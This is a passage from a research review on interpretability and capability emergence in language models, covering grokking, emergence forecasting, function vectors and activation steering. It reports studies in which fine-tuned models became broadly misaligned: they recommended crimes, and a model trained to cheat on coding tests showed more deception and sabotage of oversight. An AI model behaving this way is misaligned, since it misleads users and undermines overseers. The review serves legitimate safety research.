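| 10,000 | 77% | 93% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 95% | 79% |

With 200 examples, a probe can do better or worse on a wider model depending on how the signal is distributed. In the last column, the wider model has exactly as much readable information but appears to have less. The same problem could affect the evaluation awareness results, since both scaling studies built their probes from only 203 pairs of examples, and the difficulty probes, which used 500 problems for models with thousands of dimensions. Training on more data would show whether a drop such as Gemma's comes at least partly from error in estimating the direction.

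Several of the studies include partial safeguards. Griffiths and Musolesi tested an untrained model at each size, and the scores rose only from 24.2 to 26.1, so architecture explains little of their main curve. Gurnee and Tegmark repeated their experiments using only the principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. This cut the number of probe parameters by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and made it possible to compare models using probes with the same number of inputs.

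The choice of layer adds a smaller bias. Most of these papers report a probe's accuracy at the best layer, which slightly overstates it, and the effect tends to be larger in models with more layers. Lugoloobi and Russell also chose among token positions.

Training data is probably a larger problem when a curve combines model families. Gurnee and Tegmark found a large gap between Llama 2 and Pythia, even between models with about 7 billion parameters. They suspect the cause is that Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. If the small models in a plot come from a family trained on less data and the large ones from a family trained on more, the plot will show an increase even if size has no effect. This problem doesn't arise within Pythia because its models share their training data.

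### Gradual curves and missing sizes

A jump is visible only if the model sizes on either side of it are reasonably close. The table compares series of models in which researchers used the same probe at every size.

| Study and models | Number of sizes | Largest step between neighbouring sizes | Shape of the probe curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and Musolesi, own models | 4 | 8-fold | Gradual rise that levels off |
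| Gurnee and Tegmark, Llama 2 | 3 | 5-fold | Gradual rise |
| Manek, Qwen 2.5 | 6 | 3-fold | Up and down |
| Manek, Gemma 2 | 3 | 4.5-fold | Decline |
| *Functional Metacognition*, main series | 4 | 23-fold | Rise to perfect accuracy |

The gradual rises come from scores that give partial credit, such as R², word overlap and rank correlation. The claimed threshold comes from accuracy, in a series of models with a very large size gap between the two smallest. Probing therefore shares the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues identified in behavioural tests, where the choice of score can affect whether a change looks gradual or sudden. So far, linear readability usually seems to change gradually within a model family when scores give partial credit. The exceptions are too confounded to establish a sudden change, but no study has tested enough model sizes to rule one out for any particular feature.

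Most of these properties are also not emergent capabilities. Locations, dates and semantic roles help predict text at any model size, so there is little reason to expect them to appear suddenly. More importantly, small models may already contain some of the information relevant to tasks they fail. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) examined knowledge of mythology from ten cultures in 18 models with 1.2 to 32 billion parameters. Activations clustered by culture in all of them, even when a model's answers defaulted to Greek and Roman mythology. With the logit lens, the answer began to appear only in roughly the last tenth of the layers, regardless of model size. The clusters are weaker evidence than they look, because the study used only 270 items and a plotting method designed to find directions that separate the labels. If the result holds up under stricter tests,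 larger models would differ from smaller ones mainly in how they use the information.

None of these studies shows how much the curve would vary if someone trained the same models again. Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the probing and fine-tuning with five seeds, but not the pre-training. Zhao and colleagues found that small transformers of the same size can succeed or fail at a task depending on the random seed. A dip at one size, such as the one for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, could therefore be specific to that model rather than an effect of its size.

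## Can activations reveal a capability before behaviour does?

Most model families come in only a few sizes, but researchers can save hundreds of checkpoints while training a single model. They can then check whether a change in the activations comes before, during or after a jump in the model's scores. A change that comes before the jump is a precursor. To forecast the jump, researchers must also predict its timing before seeing it and avoid false alarms in training runs without a jump.

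### From memorising to generalising

The best-understood jump during training is grokking, in which accuracy on new examples rises long after the network has learned its training examples perfectly. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in small transformers that learn addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112, so 112 + 3 = 2. They trained a one-layer model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%.

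The team worked out the finished model's algorithm from its weights. The model places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and compares the total with the angle of every possible answer. The angle for a number a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The embedding supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the attention and MLP layers combine them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

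and a similar one for the sine. The output layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

A single circle separates some answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer wrong by 8 gets a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct one, because 14 × 8 is almost 113. The model used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer wrong by 8 gets about 1.4.

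The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. The map from MLP activations to output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each k. The predicted function of a + b explains at least 93% of the variance in the activations' projection onto each direction. Nanda and colleagues halved the loss by keeping only these ten directions. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a model would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. The sines and cosines are therefore linearly decodable, and the model uses them. A linear probe could also have found them, but only if a researcher had thought to train it on functions such as the cosine of 14 × 2π(a + b)/113.

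### Progress before the jump

A progress measure is a quantity that improves smoothly before a jump and is causally linked to it. Nanda and colleagues defined two. The restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the parts that belong to the five values of k. The excluded loss, measured on the training pairs, is the loss when those parts are removed. It shows how well the model would do from memory alone.

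| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The model builds the circular algorithm during 8,000 epochs in which its loss on new pairs hardly changes, because the memorised answers still interfere. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, then removes the memorised answers, since the circular algorithm solves the task with smaller weights. Performance on new pairs jumps during this cleanup. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the models did not grok.

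However, this precursor could be seen only in hindsight, because computing either loss requires the five values of k, which came from the finished model. The team also tracked how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which can be measured without knowing the frequencies in advance. But this measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when the loss on new pairs was already dropping.

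Progress measures of this kind don't transfer easily to other tasks either. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one Fourier measure tracks grokking well for modular addition, but multiplication needs a different one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work showing that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism even for addition. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will happen.

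The Windows on Theory blog essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares such sudden gains to an athlete who jumps steadily higher until they clear a one-metre hurdle. The restricted loss corresponds to the height of the jump. For many real tasks, though, we may not know what corresponds to height until a model has solved them.

### Signals that do not need a known algorithm

A general warning signal would have to work without this knowledge. One candidate is the curvature of the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the model's weights. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) builds on modular arithmetic experiments in which the weights moved mostly along one line during training. Curvature at right angles to that line grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the model generalised. Blocking movement at right angles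 to the line prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not speed it up. The paper extends the test to two other tasks, translating commands into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that curvature can change tens of thousands of steps before accuracy does. It also reports that curvature grows in runs that never generalise, so this signal can produce false alarms.

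*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looked for late generalisation in a 7-billion-parameter language model whose layers send each token through a few of many sub-networks. As the model went from memorising to generalising, these routes became more similar and more consistent. The routing measures track generalisation without a separate test set, so they could be useful for monitoring, but this does not mean they change before the model's behaviour does.

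### Hidden abilities in image generators

Researchers can also intervene on a checkpoint to see whether it can do something that ordinary prompts don't elicit. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did this with image generators, not language models. They trained small diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, on images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked for a small blue circle, a combination the models had never seen, in three ways:

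- an ordinary prompt
- steering, by adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as "blue"
- an exaggerated prompt, with a stronger blue than usual

With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and the others never did. Steering and exaggerated prompts worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

The interventions probably revealed an ability the models already had rather than supplying it, because neither worked much before 6,000 steps and both began to work at about the same point. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually succeeded, Park and colleagues also copied the module that processes the prompt from the final checkpoint into earlier ones. These hybrids produced correct images from about the same step. The models seem to have learned to combine size and colour before they learned to connect prompts to this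 ability.

The gap can be much longer. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, steering could make the model produce women with hats from about 500,000 training steps, but ordinary prompts still could not after 2 million.

Park and colleagues contrast their results with grokking, where the mechanism grows gradually. In their models, the ability appeared suddenly even under intervention. But they measured it by how many images a classifier judged correct, and such a score can make gradual improvement look sudden. The method also requires a researcher to know which concept to strengthen, so it can confirm a suspected ability but is less likely to reveal an unexpected one. Park and colleagues propose that generative models in general have such hidden abilities, although their evidence comes mostly from simple synthetic images.

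### Fine-tuning a small model to predict a larger one

Fine-tuning can also bring out an ability early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues used this effect in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) to predict when larger models would show an ability when given ordinary prompts with a few examples. Their method tests behaviour after changing the weights and does not require measuring activations.

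They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Like Du and colleagues, they measured progress by pre-training loss, and they described emergence as a flat line with a bend:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pre-training loss, B is the score before emergence, A is the slope afterwards, and E is the loss at which the ability emerges. Fine-tuning on a task raised E, so weaker models could already do it, and more fine-tuning data raised E further. The team fitted this shift with

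E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They then extrapolated D down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers fitted the formula only to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which had trivial scores without fine-tuning, and checked the predictions against the larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true value. They then left out the strongest of these checkpoints to see how early they could make a successful prediction. The table compares the compute used to train the strongest model they needed for this with the compute used to train the first model that showed the ability.

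| Benchmark | Compute ahead of emergence |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This comes closer to a forecast than the progress measures do, because the formula did not use the larger models' results. But the team already knew when the abilities had emerged and compared different versions of the formula on the same four benchmarks, so the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

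They also predicted that if Meta had trained larger versions of LLaMA 2 on the same data, the models would most likely have begun to solve APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion, so this prediction remains untested. By their calculation, increasing the size from 70 to 325 billion parameters lowers the loss by only 0.15 nats, so at that scale a prediction accurate to within 0.1 nats could still be wrong by a large factor in model size.

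Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits, which favours the first explanation. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the question as open, and points out that a fourfold range is too short for predictions about models that are orders of magnitude larger. OpenAI has predicted performance with 1,000 times more compute, but only for abilities that had already emerged.

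### Effective rank and 120 emergence events

Most of these experiments follow one or a few abilities. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) compared several internal measures across many. It trained five transformers, with 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on a mixture of eight tasks: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, which gives 24 abilities per model and 120 emergence events. An ability counted as emerged once accuracy stayed above 10% for five checkpoints in a row. Because levels of the same task and models of similar size behave alike, Billa estimates that the 120 events are worth about 40 independent observations.

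The most successful measure was the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of directions in which they spread out. To calculate it, Billa ran 200 examples of a task through the model and put the final-layer activations into a matrix. The singular values σᵢ of this matrix describe how far the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values, then

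effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Unlike a probe, effective rank needs no labels, but it doesn't show what any direction encodes.

In the first 200 steps, the effective rank fell sharply for every task and then partly recovered. Nearly all levels of the four easy tasks (copying, reversing, comparing and parity) emerged within 1,000 steps, during or soon after this collapse. Most levels of the four hard tasks took thousands of steps to emerge. Billa counted the effective rank as leading if its changes correlated most strongly with later changes in behaviour.

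| Parameters | Rank leads, all tasks | Rank leads, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 1.8 million | 87.5% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 37.5% | 75% |
| 25.2 million | 25% | 75% |

In the smallest model, the median lead was about 700 steps. The overall rate falls in larger models because the easy tasks emerge at the same time as the collapse. The 75–100% rate for hard tasks comes from only four tasks, so 75% may be just three cases. The method also searched for the strongest correlation at offsets from 20 checkpoints earlier to 20 later. If the peak fell at random among these 41 offsets, the rank would lead almost half the time. The two rates for the 25.2-million-parameter model are inconsistent, because three of the four hard tasks would already be 37.5% of all eight tasks. The paper gives no rates for the largest model.

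### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the loss landscape around a model's weights. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For a model with two weights, x and y, a loss of x² + y² gives λ = 1. If the loss is x², y can change freely and λ is ½. A low coefficient therefore means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Researchers estimate it for real networks by moving the weights randomly near their current values and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

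Billa compared this coefficient with behaviour for 24 abilities, apparently all in the smallest model, since the paper's compute budget lists the estimate only for that size. The coefficient changed at the same checkpoint as behaviour in 23 cases, later in one, and earlier in none. This is unlikely to be an accident of the method, because random peaks would rarely fall exactly at zero lag.

In the first version of the paper, Billa contrasts this result with earlier work that Billa says found changes in the coefficient before changes in behaviour. But Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, claim only that the changes coincide. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression model with about 50,000, and divided training into stages wherever the coefficient levelled off.

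| Training steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or more tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, and with them better use of context |

A fifth stage matched no change the team could identify. Some stages last thousands of steps, so behaviour could change well before or after the coefficient and still fall in the same stage. The two studies therefore disagree less than Billa suggests. Their training data also differed, because Hoogland and colleagues trained each model on a single kind of data rather than on eight separate tasks.

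Hoogland and colleagues found an earlier sign of the induction heads. During the second stage, the heads that would later work together began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's output changed measurably. Like the restricted loss, this measure requires knowing the mechanism, in this case which heads to examine.

### Why the early signal predicted so little

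A measure can change before behaviour does and still give little information about which ability will come next. Billa tested this with the lowest effective rank each task reached during the early collapse. Across all tasks, this rank's correlation with the order of emergence ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, depending on the model, but the result looks much weaker when we separate the pairs of tasks.

| Pairs of tasks | Order predicted correctly |
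|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 88% |
| Both hard | 78% |
| Both easy | 27% |
| Order reverses between model sizes | 26% |

Guessing would get 50%. The high correlation therefore comes mainly from separating easy tasks from hard ones, which can be done from the task descriptions alone. The easy tasks have hardly any order to predict. In the 85-million-parameter model, all four emerged at step 200 at the middle level of difficulty.

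The 78% for hard tasks is also only three percentage points above a simple baseline. Multiplication always came last among tasks of the same level, and it appears in three of the six possible pairs. Putting multiplication last and guessing the order of the other three pairs at random would average 75%.

Predicting reversals in the order of emergence is a more demanding test. At the middle level, for example, the smallest model learned addition after 6,000 steps and modular arithmetic after 8,000, while the next model learned modular arithmetic first, after 6,000 steps, and addition after 8,500. The lowest effective rank stayed close to 2 for modular arithmetic at every size and averaged about 4 for addition. A measure that puts two tasks in the same order at every size cannot predict a reversal.

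Billa looked for the same signals in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using seven sets of prompts for skills such as arithmetic and factual recall. The early collapse recurred in the two smaller models, for which the study had checkpoints from the start of training. But the effective rank changed after behaviour did in the smallest model, and the results were mixed in the middle one. In the largest, nothing unusual happened around step 65,000, when its arithmetic is known to change abruptly.

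Billa's explanation is that Pythia learned many skills at once from ordinary text. In the first experiment, every example had a task label and came from the same source as the training data, so training shaped the activations for each task directly. The Pythia prompts were tests written afterwards, and a skill such as deduction has no clear boundary in the training text. This is plausible, but noise could also have hidden a real signal because some of the prompt sets were small, with only 16 prompts for in-context learning, and the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

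### What a forecast requires

A forecast based on activations should also be more accurate than a guess based on when an ability usually appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia models of each size that differed only in their random seed. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, the ability emerged at different times in different runs. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. A researcher could make a reasonable guess from these averages without using activations, so an internal measure is useful only if it helps predict how a particular run will differ from them.

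*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) claims to predict when a capability will emerge in individual runs of small models, with a range of uncertainty. Howe fixed the predictions before collecting the data to test them. To measure false alarms, Howe included 33 runs where the capability could not develop because the necessary training data had been removed or the architecture altered. The curvature signal for grokking would probably do badly on a test like this.

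At best, a rule based on training loss ranked the runs as well as Howe's method did, with a correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps. Howe calls this a "nowcast" because it mostly detects a jump that is already about to happen.

The evidence from public language models is weaker. Howe found that the internal precursor came before the ability in Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2. In OLMo-2, it was present after 1 billion training tokens, when the ability was still absent. But the jump came at the same token count in every Pythia series Howe examined, so these checkpoints cannot be used to test whether the method distinguishes runs where the jump comes early from runs where it comes late. The forecasts also cover only abilities that someone has already named and whose internal precursor is known.

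## Do single directions control the behaviours that emerge?

A direction in a model's activations can change before a behaviour appears without causing that behaviour. To test whether it is a cause, researchers alter the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Two well-studied cases are in-context learning, whose mechanism changes with model size, and emergent misalignment, which appears after fine-tuning.

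### Adding and removing a direction

To steer a model, researchers choose a vector v (often the difference between class means), a strength α, a layer and token positions, and then change each activation h there to h + αv. Directional ablation changes h to h − (h · v)v, where v has length one.

For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (5, 5), so that the projection of h onto v is 7. Steering with α = 2 gives (6.2, 6.6) and raises the projection to 9. Ablating h instead gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers the projection to 0. But if an activation's projection starts at −3, ablation raises it to 0, which can strengthen the behaviour the researcher wants to remove.

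| Intervention | What success shows | What failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards the behaviour | The direction is sufficient to trigger the behaviour in that setting | The direction only correlates with the behaviour, or the layer or strength is wrong |
| Ablating the direction | The behaviour depends on something along that direction | The model does not use the direction, or has another route to the same behaviour |

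If ablating a direction removes a behaviour but the model also stops writing coherent text, the result is weak evidence that the direction controls the behaviour. Ablation at one layer can also fail because later layers add the direction back, which Gurnee and colleagues had to prevent in their J-space experiments.

### A vector that stands for a task

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model answers "late". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked whether the model condenses such examples into a vector that represents the task. They extracted these "function vectors" in five steps:

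1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Average these effects over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest ones. In GPT-J, the team kept 10 of 448 heads.
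5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the selected heads.

The sum is the function vector. Todd and colleagues added it to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. The team tested only questions that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples, so accuracy measures how much of that performance the vector recovers.

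| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Without the antonym vector, GPT-J continued the phrase "The word 'x', means", where x is a real word, with the antonym of x 1.5% of the time. The vector raised this to 55.2%.

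A function vector identifies the task, and later layers carry it out. No fixed shift between word meanings could produce antonyms, because if adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would leave "hot" unchanged, and v would have to be zero. The vectors also lose most of their effect when Todd and colleagues add them in late layers. They conclude that a function vector triggers nonlinear computation in the layers that follow.

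Adding and subtracting function vectors can sometimes produce a vector for another task. To get a vector for "name the capital of the last country in this list", the team added the vectors for "copy the last item" and "name the capital of the first country", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". GPT-J reached 60% accuracy with this vector, compared with 32% after ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic gave only 6% accuracy for translating the last word into French, compared with 45% after ten examples.

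### Which attention heads drive in-context learning?

These experiments show that a function vector can trigger a task, but not that a model relies on the same heads when it reads a normal prompt. Olsson and colleagues had offered a rival explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), where they argued that induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, play a major role in in-context learning even in large models.

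In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two explanations by ablating heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both mechanisms and took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But heads that scored highly on one mechanism also tended to do so on the other, so ablating the induction heads would also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

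To separate the two, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over the tasks, which does less damage than setting it to zero, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered it substantially.

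The difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating either group had a similar effect, so studying only small models could easily have led researchers to credit the wrong mechanism in larger ones. The function-vector scores showed no clear trend with size, so how strongly a head carries a task vector is a poor guide to how much the whole model depends on it.

Part of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from differences in measurement. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Using context to predict ordinary text and learning a task from ten examples are different abilities that seem to depend on different heads.

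Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Accuracy on the tasks began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads cannot explain the first gains. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had high induction scores earlier in training, but the heads that ended up as induction heads never had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help function-vector heads develop. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training, because ablating them in a finished model cannot show whether they were needed earlier.

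This is good evidence that a small group of heads matters for in-context learning, and that the most important group changes with model size. It is weaker evidence about directions, because ablating a head removes its entire output rather than a single direction.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning rather than size, and Turner and colleagues have studied it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions that Betley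 and colleagues had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as teaching material for a security course.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction that seemed to explain much of the change. In a misaligned model, they subtracted the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones. Adding the resulting vector to the original model made it misaligned, and ablating it made many different misaligned models more aligned. The directions from different training datasets were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

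In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with fine-tuned models rather than labelled answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and on insecure code. All these copies became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

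To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 2.1 million directions, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured how active each direction was on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 of those that had become more active. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.

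The most effective direction is called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its average activity also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from all the aligned ones.

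Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the directions for malicious or sarcastic characters because such characters are more likely to give bad advice. Those directions also affect answers to other questions, so the misbehaviour spreads. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) supports part of this account in other models, where fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and weakened those for refusal and empathy. However, most of the 200 features with the largest increases or decreases had no obvious connection with alignment.

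The toxic persona direction could also give an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were incorrect, while misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The team also trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the direction was more active in it than in a model that had not learned to cheat. On other tests it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight.

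### One direction or several?

OpenAI's results suggest that no single direction controls all of the misalignment. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona direction made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering with a direction for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. None of the fine-tuned models had the same mixture of misbehaviours as a model steered with any one of the ten directions.

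The direction also depends on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared datasets in different formats and found similar directions for models trained on advice or general conversation. These directions had low, sometimes negative, similarity to those from models trained on code. In a copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice, ablating the insecure-code direction increased misalignment, while ablating the copy's own direction reduced it. The increase may have occurred because the copy's activations had negative projections onto the code direction, which ablation would raise to zero.

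Transfer between model families is uneven too. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested directions from four families against random directions of matched size. Directions from Gemma and Qwen suppressed misalignment in other families, but those from Llama worked poorly elsewhere, although directions from other models worked well in Llama. The strength of a model's misalignment did not predict how well its directions transferred, since Gemma's transferred well even though it was the least misaligned.

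Steering with a related concept can also correct only part of the misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B and added it to a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the steering method. Honesty on a separate test rose from 46.2% to 79.4% or 74.6%, compared with 56.3% for the original model. The steered model was more honest than the original but still much more misaligned, so a loss of honesty cannot fully explain the misalignment.

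The effect of steering also depends on its strength and the layer where it is applied. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the most misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B at a moderate steering strength. Stronger steering made the text degenerate, which lowered the measured rate of misalignment without making the model safer. Steering at layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect. Misalignment also increased as the experimenters kept more dimensions of the steering vectors, which suggests that the behaviour depends on a small group of directions rather than one.

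### Why steering is unreliable

A steering vector that works on average can have no effect or the opposite effect on some prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from the University of Tübingen, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vector. Braun studied Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each training question, the method takes the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracts the activation for the answer that does not. The steering vector is the average of these differences.

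Two geometric measures predicted how reliably a behaviour could be steered. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the individual differences and their average, which is used as the steering vector. Suppose half of the differences are (1, 3) and the other half are (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each difference, because the second component cancels out even though it holds most of the contrast for every question. Steering then pushes every prompt in a direction that poorly matches all of the individual differences.

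The other measure is separability, the distance between the two groups of activations along the steering direction relative to the spread within each group. Behaviours with a clear gap between the groups were easier to steer. Researchers can compute both measures from the training activations, so they can see that a vector may work poorly before trying it on new prompts.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation but do not establish it, because low agreement could also come from questions that mix several behaviours, or from a model that barely represents the behaviour.

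Braun also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Since different vectors can steer the same behaviour, we cannot assume that a successful one is the model's own representation of that behaviour.

### Predicting where steering will work

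Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test that requires no steering. It applies the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation straight to the output layer, and records how often the correct next token ranks first. Billa calls this linear accessibility. A small neural network, trained to adjust the activation before it reaches the output layer, provides a comparison. The two scores give three predictions:

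| Logit lens | Neural network | Prediction for difference-of-means steering |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model does not yet represent the answer, so no steering method will work |
| Low | High | Steering will fail, but a nonlinear method might work |
| High | High | Steering will work |

Billa tested this on 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, in five models. The rank correlation between the highest logit-lens accuracy in any layer and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91. Some of this correlation comes from sets for which both numbers are near zero. Among sets with a logit-lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

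Ordinary probes were much less useful for choosing a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a logistic regression separated prompts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues could similarly read evaluation awareness from activations but hardly use it to restore performance. Billa's description of the middle row as "nonlinearly encoded" is also questionable, because a linear probe could read the distinction. The problem may be that the distinction did not lie along directions that the output layer reads.

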